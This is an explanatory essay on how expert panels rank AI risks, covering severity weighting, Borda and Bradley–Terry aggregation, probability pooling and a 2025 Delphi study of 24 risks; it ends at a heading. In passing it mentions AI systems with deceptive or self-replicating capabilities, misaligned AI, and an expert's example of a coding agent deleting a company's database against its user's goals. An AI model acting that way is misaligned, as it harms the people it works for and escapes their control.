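# Ranking AI risks with expert panels when judges weigh frequency and severity differently

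## How judges who agree on the facts can rank AI risks differently

A risk ranking lists possible harms in order of how much attention they deserve. Governments, companies and research groups make these rankings because they have limited money and staff and must decide what to address first. Rankings of artificial intelligence (AI) risks rely heavily on expert panels. Police and banks keep some records of fraud with cloned voices, but there is no series of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. Organisers therefore use elicitation, a fixed procedure for asking experts for numbers, ratings, choices or rankings. Aggregation is the rule that combines the judges' answers into one result.

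When experts on a panel disagree, some of them are often mistaken about the facts. But two judges who accept the same figures for every risk can still rank the risks very differently, because one cares more about how often a harm happens and the other about how bad it is.

### Scenario, unit and period

A question such as "how serious is the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks?" has a definite answer only once the organisers fix what the judges should imagine, what counts as harm and over how long. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) fixed all three for a panel of 272 experts. The period ran from late 2025 to late 2030. One scenario assumed that organisations and governments carry on as they are, without further AI-specific precautions; another assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. A rubric set out levels of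 harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

The unit of harm is the hardest of these to define. The catastrophic threshold, read literally, equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Two levels lower, the same rubric equates 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and that a judge may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to count. Any panel that covers both fraud and pandemics has this problem, because stolen savings and lost lives have to be compared on one scale.

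Judges who agree on how often an event happens will still give different probabilities if they are thinking of different periods. An event that happens on average once in fifty years has about a 2% chance of happening in any one year and nearly a 10% chance over five.

### What the law and the standards leave open

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, leaves open how to weigh probability against severity. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, but gives no rule for combining the two. Judges could multiply the two, multiply probability by the square of severity, or look up both in a coloured grid, and each method would satisfy the definition. The Act's separate definition of "systemic risk", which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, refers to reach and to effects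 on society as a whole, also without a formula.

The Act also doesn't supply a common unit for comparing harms. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a research project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with Carnegie Mellon University, treats it as a puzzle that the word "risk" implies a quantity while fundamental rights call for a qualitative judgment.

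The general international standard for risk management, ISO 31000 (*Risk management*, 2018), is looser still. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good. Likelihood may be a probability or a frequency over a given period, in words or in numbers. Each organisation sets its own criteria, which should reflect its "values, objectives and resources", and must consider "how the level of risk is to be determined". The standard's clauses on criteria and evaluation contain no rule to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact, though the rule is sensible and common, and Saeri and colleagues cite the standard as advising it. Whoever designs the exercise therefore chooses the weights or, if the designer specifies none, each judge does so separately.

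### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Frequency is how many times a harm is expected per year. For rare events it is roughly the annual probability: a frequency of 0.02 gives a 1.98% chance of at least one occurrence in a year, if occurrences are independent. Severity is how much harm one occurrence does. Expected loss multiplies the two and sums over the possible outcomes, for a stated period:

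expected annual loss = f₁ × s₁ + f₂ × s₂ + …

where each f is the frequency of one outcome and each s its severity. Suppose attacks on a power grid come in two sizes, one costing $2 billion that happens once in ten years and one costing $20 billion that happens once in a hundred. The expected annual loss is 0.1 × $2 billion plus 0.01 × $20 billion, or $400 million.

Expected loss gives a dollar of harm the same weight wherever it falls. A more general score leaves that weight open:

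score = frequency × severity^a

When the severity exponent a is 1, the score is the expected loss. A value above 1 gives rare disasters more weight than they have in the expected loss, and a value below 1 gives more weight to frequent small harms. If a risk has several outcomes, its score is the sum of their scores. Each of the four risks in the table has one outcome, and all their figures are invented.

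| Risk | Frequency per year | Severity | Expected annual loss | Rank at a = 0.9 | Rank at a = 1 | Rank at a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 50,000 | $10,000 | $500 million | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong medical advice | 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 million | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Power-grid attack | 0.02 | $20 billion | $400 million | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.0003 | $1 trillion | $300 million | 4 | 3 | 1 |

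The pandemic goes from last place to first while the exponent moves by only 0.2. Logarithms make it easy to see why, because they turn the score into a sum:

log₁₀(score) = log₁₀(frequency) + a × log₁₀(severity)

At a = 1.1, the log score is 4.70 + 1.1 × 4 = 9.10 for fraud and −3.52 + 1.1 × 12 = 9.68 for the pandemic. Converted back from logs, the pandemic's score is nearly four times that of fraud, although its expected loss is smaller. One pandemic causes a hundred million times the loss of one fraud, so raising a from 1 to 1.1 multiplies the pandemic's score relative to fraud's by about 6.3. The two risks tie when the difference in log frequency, 8.22, equals a times the difference in log severity, 8. This happens at a = 1.028, which is too close to 1 for any judge to notice the difference.

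The example is striking partly because the expected losses are close together. If fraud's expected annual loss were a hundred times the pandemic's, the exponent would have to reach 1.25 before the pandemic overtook it. The weights therefore decide the order among risks with similar expected losses but very different frequencies and severities, and they matter less where one expected loss is much larger than the rest.

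### Facts, weights and meaning

Suppose three judges each rank the pandemic first among these four risks. The first ranks by expected loss but thinks the pandemic's true frequency is 0.0006, twice the figure in the table, which brings its expected loss to $600 million. The second accepts the table and uses an exponent of 1.1. The third takes "harm" to mean deaths and so gives fraud hardly any weight. Their lists agree at the top for unrelated reasons, but a report that published only the lists would show a consensus.

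The first judge disagrees with the table about facts, so evidence such as a laboratory study or a count of near misses could change the estimate. The second judge weighs losses differently from someone who ranks by expected loss, and no discovery about pathogens will settle whether one loss of $1 trillion is worse than a hundred million losses of $10,000. The third judge differs over what the question means, which a clearer questionnaire would have prevented.

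Disagreements about meaning are common even in careful studies. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of their milder scenario short, and they note that experts may have pictured different policies. The problem was worse for their questions on the welfare of AI systems, because the rubric didn't cover harm to an AI system. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than how much the risk matters.

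Judges can also differ, more subtly, over what counts as one occurrence. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asked whether closeness in time and place, a common cause or something else separates an airline disaster from the daily disaster on the highways. The answer doesn't affect expected loss, but it changes the score under any other exponent. Suppose the 1,000 cases of wrong medical advice in the table all stem from one faulty model each year. A judge could fairly record them as a single event costing $200 million. The expected loss stays the same, but at a = 1.1 the logarithm of the score rises from 8.83 to 9.13, which moves medical advice above fraud in the ranking. This matters in practice for AI because one model may serve millions of people and repeat the same error with all of them.

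An organiser can partly separate these disagreements by asking judges to rate frequency and severity separately before they rank the risks. If two judges give the same numbers but different rankings, they differ in how they weigh frequency and severity or in how they read the question, and their written reasons may show which. A single rating of "concern" would combine the judges' estimates, weights and readings of the question.

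### The case for an exponent above 1

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) retells a thought experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One environmental problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, a second has an even chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in all three cases. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. Applying an exponent of 1.1 to the number of deaths gives the improbable catastrophe about four times the score of the 200 certain deaths.

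The reasoning is that beyond some size a disaster destroys the things that make recovery possible. A country that loses 200 people still has its hospitals, courts and farms. Rheinberger and Treich mention that the American president and vice president do not travel together, so that one crash cannot kill both. The rule protects an institution as well as two lives. Irreversibility also matters, because banks can change their checks after the first thousand voice-clone frauds, but some losses leave no chance to learn. Expected loss is a long-run average, so it is useful to someone who will live through all the years it covers, but a poor guide for someone who might not survive a bad one.

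It is unclear how much of this belongs in the exponent, so a judge who wants to give catastrophes extra weight should first check what the severity figure includes. If the pandemic's $1 trillion already includes the collapse of hospitals and decades of lost growth, an exponent of 1.1 counts them twice. If it covers only deaths and medical bills, the exponent is a crude substitute for the harms left out.

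Regulators do use exponents above 1. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, describes the limit line that the Netherlands applies to accidents with many deaths at major industrial hazards. The annual probability of an accident that kills n or more people should stay below 0.001/n². The limit is therefore one in 100,000 a year for an accident with at least ten deaths and one in ten million for an accident with at least a hundred, so a tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold. The textbook attributes this steepness to public aversion to large numbers of deaths. However, the line is a reference for judging single facilities, not a rule for scoring unlike risks. Applied to the table, an exponent of 2 would put the pandemic 60 million times above fraud, which hardly anyone would defend as a guide to spending.

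### The case for 1 or less

If every death counts equally, the exponent on the death toll is exactly 1. Linnerooth-Buyer compares two situations facing a group of 1,000 people. In one, each person runs a separate one-in-a-thousand risk of death. In the other, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 1,000 die together. Each person's risk is the same in both, and so is the expected toll of one death. Paying more to prevent the shared disaster appears to value lives more highly because they would end together, and a government that does so will, on average, save fewer people with the same money. Linnerooth-Buyer does not think this settles the matter. People may reasonably object to a shared fate they cannot control, however many die, and an exponent on the death toll does not capture that objection.

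Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that avoiding large death tolls always conflicts with sharing risk equally, though Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that his proof assumes independent risks, and the risks in real catastrophes are seldom independent. If one person is certain to die and another is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each faces a separate 50% risk, the expected toll is still one death, but there is a 25% chance of two. A planner who raises the death toll to an exponent above 1 therefore prefers the first case, even though one person bears all the risk.

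Another argument, which can take the exponent below 1, is that the evidence for rare events is weaker. Fifty thousand frauds a year leave complaints and bank records. A frequency of 0.0003 means one event in about 3,300 years, and no record can confirm it. ISO warns that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe. A cautious official may prefer to act on harms that are known to exist. But poor evidence does not make an estimate too high. The true frequency of the pandemic could just as easily be double the figure in the table, which would rank it first by expected loss alone. It is better to express this doubt as a range around the frequency, which other people can see and dispute, than to hide it in an exponent of 0.9.

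Slovic and colleagues (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths adequately models an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are also signals about the future. An AI failure that hurts nobody can matter a great deal if it reveals that a widely used safeguard does not work. This is a good objection to the exponent, which is still useful for the narrower purpose of showing how much of a disagreement can come from weights alone. The exponent does not describe how people actually weigh disasters, and Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against a general aversion to catastrophe than for it.

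### Four ways to get a ranking from a panel

Organisers of expert panels mostly use four methods, alone or in combination. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously in rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. In pairwise comparison, judges say which of two risks is greater for many pairs, and an analyst builds a ranking from their choices. In a Borda count, each judge ranks the risks, each risk gets one point for every risk ranked below it, and the points are added across judges. To estimate expected loss, judges supply frequencies and severities, and an analyst multiplies them and sums the products.

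The methods set the severity exponent differently. An estimate of expected loss explicitly sets it at 1. A judge who orders a list for a Borda count, or picks the greater of two risks, applies their own weight, usually without stating it. A Delphi survey can work either way, depending on whether judges give probabilities and levels of harm or a single rating of importance.

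## One panel of five judges under four methods

Suppose five judges accept every figure in the table of four risks but weigh severity differently. Two use an exponent of 0.9 and three use 1.1, so the panel produces only two rankings. The two judges using 0.9 rank fraud first, then medical advice, the grid attack and the pandemic. The other three rank the pandemic first, then the grid attack, fraud and medical advice.

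### Combining the same answers in different ways

An analyst who ranks by expected loss ignores the judges' rankings and puts fraud first, followed by grid attack, pandemic and medical advice. None of the five judges holds this ranking, because none uses an exponent of 1.

The Borda count gives each judge's top risk 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. Fraud gets 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 points, tying with the pandemic at 2 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9. The grid attack gets 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 and medical advice gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 4. Average ranks always give the same order as Borda points. In this case, the average rank is 2.2 for both fraud and the pandemic, 2.4 for the grid attack and 3.2 for medical advice.

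The analyst could also take a majority vote on each pair of risks. The table shows how many of the five judges rank the row's risk above the column's.

| | Fraud | Medical advice | Grid attack | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | – | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Medical advice | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grid attack | 3 | 3 | – | 2 | 8 |
| Pandemic | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | 9 |

The pandemic beats every other risk by three votes to two. The grid attack beats fraud and medical advice, and fraud beats medical advice. The majority order is therefore pandemic, grid attack, fraud, medical advice. Median ranks, which a Delphi panel might report, give the same order, but average ranks give a tie for first place.

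The majority order is the ranking of the three judges who use 1.1. For any two risks of different severity, there is one exponent at which they tie, and every judge with a higher exponent ranks the more severe risk higher. So when an odd number of judges agree on the facts, the majority ranks every pair the same way as the judge with the median exponent. An analyst who used the average exponent, 1.02, would get yet another order: grid attack, fraud, pandemic, medical advice.

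### The Bradley–Terry model

Analysts of pairwise surveys often fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judges' choices. The model gives each risk a positive strength v and predicts the chance that a judge picks A over B:

P(A over B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B)

A risk with twice the strength of another should win two-thirds of their comparisons. The analyst looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Imagine raising the logarithm of A's strength slightly. Each comparison that A won then improves the fit in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the chance the model gave A of winning it, and each comparison that A lost worsens the fit in proportion to P. At the best fit these effects cancel, which happens when A's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With five judges and three opponents, that means:

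wins of A = 5 × [P(A over B) + P(A over C) + P(A over D)]

The strengths therefore rank the risks by their number of wins. If A is stronger than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against C and against D, and a better than even chance against B. A's predicted wins then exceed B's, and so do its actual wins. Each judge gives a risk one win for every risk they rank below it, which is also how Borda points are counted, so the totals in the table match the Borda scores.

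*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry later found it independently. The link to Borda doesn't require the judges to behave as the model assumes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the link holds when the choices come from people with different values.

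For this panel the fitted strengths are 1 for fraud and the pandemic, 0.81 for the grid attack and 0.34 for medical advice. These strengths imply that about 75% of judges rank fraud above medical advice and the same share rank the pandemic above it, but the actual figures are 100% and 60%. The model fits badly because it treats the judges as interchangeable, with random errors around one shared opinion, whereas this panel consists of two camps that make no errors. Halpern and colleagues raise the same objection to a common way of training chatbots, in which developers fit a model to people's choices between answers and treat disagreements about values as noise.

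The analyst can change the result by preparing the data differently. If the five votes on each pair are first reduced to a single majority verdict, the risks rank by the number of majorities they win, a method called the Copeland rule, and the pandemic comes first with three. Halpern and colleagues report that many AI developers prepare their data this way. Using only majority verdicts also leaves the pandemic with no defeats, so its best-fitting strength is infinite. A unanimous panel would cause the same problem. Yamasaki (2026) explains in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* that the strengths are finite only if, however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

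The match with Borda also depends on the judges comparing every pair equally often. Otherwise, a risk may collect wins because it was compared mostly with lower-ranked risks. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for this, but a count of wins doesn't. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judgments of 100 items. With about 550 randomly chosen pairs, the model recovered the items' true values better than a count of wins did. With all 4,950 pairs, the count reached a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values.

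### Changing the list of risks

Suppose the organisers decide that medical advice belongs to another department and delete it from the list. With three risks left, a first place is worth two points. The pandemic now has 6 points, the grid attack 5 and fraud 4. Fraud has fallen from a tie for first place to last, though no judge has changed their mind. Each risk loses one point for every judge who ranked it above medical advice, so fraud loses five points, while the pandemic and the grid attack lose only three each.

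The Borda count therefore fails independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the group's ranking of fraud against the pandemic depend only on how the judges rank those two. Majority voting on pairs meets this condition, but it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three judges disagree about the facts as well as the weights. The first ranks fraud above the grid attack and the grid attack above the pandemic. The second ranks them grid attack, pandemic, fraud, and the third ranks them pandemic, fraud, grid attack. Majorities of two to one then prefer fraud to the grid attack, the grid attack to the pandemic, and the pandemic to fraud, which is a cycle and gives no ranking.

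The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that every method of this kind has some such weakness. Take any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more items into one group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. Arrow's theorem shows that the rule can't meet all of these conditions:

- If every judge ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the judges order A and B.
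- No single judge's ranking always decides the result.

Median ranks produce an ordered list from any set of answers and meet the conditions on unanimity and dictators. They must therefore sometimes depend on irrelevant items too, although they don't in this example. The theorem doesn't apply to expected loss, which uses the amounts of harm as well as their order. The difference between fraud's $500 million and the pandemic's $300 million stays the same whatever else is on the list.

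Organisers of AI risk panels seldom delete a risk between rounds, but they always have to decide how finely to divide the subject. Suppose the list contains two overlapping entries, "wrong medical advice" and "wrong answers about health", which every judge treats as nearly the same and ranks side by side. Or suppose it divides the 1,000 cases a year between two separate entries of 500 cases each, perhaps one for chatbots and one for hospital software. Each half is then less serious than the grid attack in the eyes of the judges who use 0.9. The Borda scores of the other three risks are:

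| Medical advice on the list | Fraud | Grid attack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 4 | 5 | **6** |
| One entry | **9** | 8 | **9** |
| Two overlapping entries | **14** | 11 | 12 |
| Two entries of 500 cases each | 14 | **15** | 12 |

Fraud, the grid attack and the pandemic can each come first, depending on how the organisers list a risk that no judge puts first.

Splitting an entry can also change a ranking by expected loss. If the organisers divide fraud into fraud against individuals and fraud against companies, at $250 million each, both halves rank below the pandemic. The analyst can restore the original ranking by adding the two amounts, but adding the halves' Borda points would not restore fraud's original Borda score.

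Extra entries can help even when the judges agree. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers. They describe an earlier test in which researchers entered identical copies of a model and one copy finished several places above the other. Each copy collects its own random sample of votes, so a company with several copies has several chances of a lucky result. If readers look only at the top of the list, a topic with five entries in a small pairwise survey has the same advantage over a topic with one.

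### The case for Borda

Defenders of the Borda count can reply that medical advice isn't irrelevant. All five judges rank fraud above it, but two rank the pandemic below it, which shows that those two give the pandemic a low priority. A majority vote discards this information because it treats a five-to-none win the same as a three-to-two win. The Borda count uses every position in every ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, it favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrower but stronger support. That is useful to an organisation that needs all its departments to accept the list.

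However, a rank is a poor measure of how strongly a judge feels. Raising the exponent from 1.1 to 1.3 increases the pandemic's score from about four times fraud's to about 150 times, but the judge's ranking stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, but a minority would benefit greatly from the information. The Borda count favours leaving it out, although including it does more good on average. They also prove that, in general, no amount of comparison data is enough to work out the average benefit when people's values differ in ways the data don't record.

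Borda also rewards tactical answers. Any one of the judges who use 1.1 could break the tie by falsely ranking fraud below medical advice, which would cut fraud's score to 8 and leave the pandemic alone in first place. The same false ranking would not help the pandemic in a majority vote.

The Borda count is therefore a reasonable way to summarise rankings when the list is stable, its entries are similarly broad and the judges have no reason to misreport, but it is a bad way to decide how much more one risk matters than another. An organiser can check the result by removing each entry in turn and seeing whether the order of the others changes.

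### When the judges disagree about the facts

Now suppose the analyst ranks by expected loss, but the judges disagree about how likely the pandemic is. Their estimates of its annual probability are 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, ranging from one in a hundred to one in a million. They still agree that it would cost $1 trillion and accept the figures for the other risks.

| Method of pooling | Annual probability | Expected annual loss | Pandemic's rank |
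|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0020 | $2.0 billion | 1 |
| Median | 0.0001 | $100 million | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 0.000063 | $63 million | 4 |

The arithmetic mean adds the five probabilities and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root, which is the same as averaging their exponents: (−2 − 4 − 4 − 5 − 6)/5 = −4.2, for a mean of 10^−4.2. The judge who gave 10^−2 accounts for 98% of the arithmetic mean. Without that judge, the pandemic would have an expected loss of $53 million and rank last.

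Which mean is right depends on why the judges disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the arithmetic mean is correct when each number is the probability under one possible account of the world, only one account applies, and nobody knows which. If the accounts are equally likely, the overall probability is the average of the numbers. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues similarly that an outsider who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and can't tell whom to trust, should use the average, 5.5%. Tammet and colleagues also show that neither mean is correct when the experts have independent evidence, because that evidence should accumulate.

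The arithmetic mean also suits expected loss because it makes the panel's expected loss equal to the average of the judges' own. The analyst gets the same result whether they pool the probabilities of two kinds of pandemic separately and then add them, or add them first and then pool. Under geometric pooling, the answer can again depend on how the organiser divides the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. If the analyst pools heavy rain, light rain and no rain geometrically and scales the results to add up to 100%, the chance of no rain rises to about 51.5%.

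The main complaint against the arithmetic mean is that very low estimates barely affect it. If the most sceptical judge moved from one in a million to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the expected loss under the geometric mean would fall from $63 million to $16 million. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this sensitivity to low estimates as a possible reason why geometric pooling has typically done better than averaging on real forecasts. The same sensitivity is a danger when a judge is careless, because a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four judges estimate.

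Consistency is another argument for the geometric mean of odds (a probability divided by its complement, and almost the same as the probability for events this rare). It gives the same result whether estimates are pooled before or after updating on new evidence, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose the judges learn of an incident that they all consider a thousand times more likely if a pandemic is coming this year than if it isn't. With the arithmetic mean, the pooled probability of a pandemic is 22% if each judge updates before the analyst pools, but 67% if the analyst pools first and then updates. Geometric pooling gives 5.9% in either order. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes geometric pooling as an average of the experts' evidence.

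Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is worth having. They think the weights should change after the incident, because a judge who thought it likely beforehand has earned more trust than one who thought it very unlikely. In this example, the analyst gets the 67% by raising the first judge's weight from 20% to 72%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no pooling formula can have external Bayesianity and also give the same answer whether the analyst adds or pools first, so the analyst must choose between the two properties.

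The median is the most robust of the three. The highest estimate could be 1% or 90% and the median would stay at one in ten thousand. This protects the panel from typing errors and wild guesses, but it also means a judge who knows something the others don't has no more influence than one who guesses slightly above the middle.

The arithmetic mean seems the best starting point for a ranking by expected loss. Estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000 probably come from different accounts of how an engineered pandemic could happen, and the organiser doesn't know which is correct. Geometric pooling has a good record on questions whose answers forecasters eventually learned, but it has no such record for events this rare. Equal weights imply a 20% chance that the most worried judge is right, which may be too high. But even if the organiser cut that judge's weight to 5% and split the rest equally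 among the other four, the pandemic's expected loss would be about $550 million, still more than fraud's. The sensible next step is to ask the most worried judge for reasons.

### What an exchange of reasons can change

A Delphi survey includes this step between rounds. The most worried judge might turn out to have estimated the chance per century rather than per year. A 1% chance per century is about one in ten thousand per year, the same as the two middle estimates. With that correction, the pandemic's expected loss is $62 million by the arithmetic mean, $100 million by the median and $25 million by the geometric mean, and it comes last by all three. Or the judge might describe a weakness in laboratory screening that the others hadn't heard of. If all four then raised their estimates to one in a thousand, the pandemic would come first by all three. In both cases, the discussion affects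 the ranking more than the choice of pooling formula does.

Differences in weights need not shrink in the same way. They can remain even when the judges agree on every fact and on what the question means, although a good argument might persuade a judge to change their weights.

A small shift in weights can still change the ranking substantially. If one of the three judges who use a weight of 1.1 moved to 0.9 between rounds, the pandemic would drop from first place to last, and the majority order would become fraud, medical advice, grid attack, pandemic. The final ranking would be the same whether a convincing argument had persuaded that judge or the judge had deferred to a senior colleague.

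## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The five judges are fictional, but in late 2025 a real panel of 272 experts faced the same choices. Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed them in three Delphi rounds on 24 AI risks, from biased decisions to AI-assisted weapons. The answers support at least three rankings. The study first presents a ranking by average severity level, which is easy to mistake for a ranking by expected loss.

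### Three rounds of anonymous answers

The Delphi method dates from the early Cold War. In 1963 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND, an American research institute, published an experiment on estimating bomb requirements. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. They kept the experts apart, passed information between them and repeated the question over several rounds. They wanted the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree with whoever spoke first or held the highest rank. Delphi studies still use much the same method.

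The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could explain them if they wished. In October and November they saw the spread of the group's answers and anonymous comments, with summaries, and could revise their ratings. Their earlier answers were already filled in on the second form, which saved effort but may have discouraged changes.

One AI-written summary mentioned the view that AI systems have no goals of their own. One expert replied in the comments that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal, and one that conflicts with its user's. Another raised their scores for competition between AI developers after reading that firms in a race might cut corners on safety. Others wrote that they stood by their first estimates. The paper doesn't compare the final answers with the first ones, so it is unclear how common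 such changes were or whether they altered the ranking.

Of the experts who took part, 214 finished all three rounds. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other panelists presumably came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

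The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. The average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so a difference in severity ratings between two risks can partly reflect who rated them.

### One hundred points over five levels

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. According to MIT FutureTech, the points represented how likely each level was "to occur from" the risk between 2025 and 2030. The experts did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world with pragmatic mitigations. The rubric defined every level in ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were instructed to use the highest level among them.

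The table shows two of the ten areas. Its last column gives an assumed typical loss for each level, which is not from the study but is used in the calculations below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Assumed typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | $100,000 |
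| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | $10 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | $1 trillion |

One expert on discrimination expected biased systems to spread through hiring, credit and criminal justice, and put 70 points on "substantial" (3) and 30 on "severe" (4). MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* converts such an answer into a single score by multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results, which here gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. A risk's mean severity is the average of these scores over everyone who rated it.

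Spreading points is better than picking one level because an expert who expects moderate harm but fears a disaster can record both. The team then loses most of that information by reducing the spread to a mean.

### Three rankings from the same panel

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column shows how many experts named each risk when asked for up to three that concerned them most.

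| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Named as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | Not in first five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Not in first five |

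"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with skills such as deception, weapons design or self-replication, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead to unsafe products. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the experts' answers. They measure how much the average depends on which experts took part, but not whether the experts are right.

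The top three risks are tied on mean severity, and the top five differ by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their chances of catastrophe differ more. Ranking by chance of catastrophe puts dangerous capabilities first and weapons second, and moves competitive dynamics below power centralization. Misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against human goals or values, has a chance of catastrophe of about 17%, and governance failure has one of about 14%. Both are outside the top five by severity but rank above false information on this measure, so false information drops from fifth place to seventh at best.

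False information ranks higher than dangerous capabilities by mean severity because experts were surer that it would do at least moderate harm. Without the points that experts gave to catastrophe, the average severity level is 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for dangerous capabilities.

The question about top concerns gives a third order. Weapons and cyberattacks come first, power centralization second, and disinformation and influence third (22.1%), followed by loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities, both at 21.6%. The biggest mismatch Saeri and colleagues report is for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. They suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside the field, or that experts were weighing factors the rubric doesn't fully capture.

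The written reasons support the second explanation. One expert named overreliance because it would develop silently and be hard to reverse, and deliberately left out probable risks that governments or companies were likely to fix. Another chose biased decisions, misinformation and manipulation because they are already happening and will get worse. A third roughly combined likelihood with the scale of the harm, and was the only one of the three who came close to ranking by expected loss. The other two could have agreed with every probability in the study and still have chosen differently.

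The two questions also had different respondents. Everyone could choose from all 24 risks when naming concerns, but each expert rated severity only in their own fields. The paper says all 272 experts saw the concern question. But the published percentages fit 213 answers (for example, 57 experts naming weapons and 50 naming power centralization), which is about the number who finished the survey.

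A count of top-three choices also gives no votes to a risk that every expert ranks fourth, whereas a Borda count would give it points. The team had good reasons to choose the top-three format, because ranking all 24 risks would be tiring and unreliable towards the bottom, and officials often have to pick a few priorities. But the resulting percentages give little information about the risks in the middle of the list. Even the leading risk made only 26.8% of the experts' top threes, about twice the 12.5% that the average risk gets if everyone names three.

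The project presents the results in more than one order. By default, the severity chart described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* sorts risks by the catastrophic level. The page misleadingly labels the figure for that level as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic". The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average number of points that experts put on catastrophe, not the share of experts who predicted one.

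### Why mean severity is not expected loss

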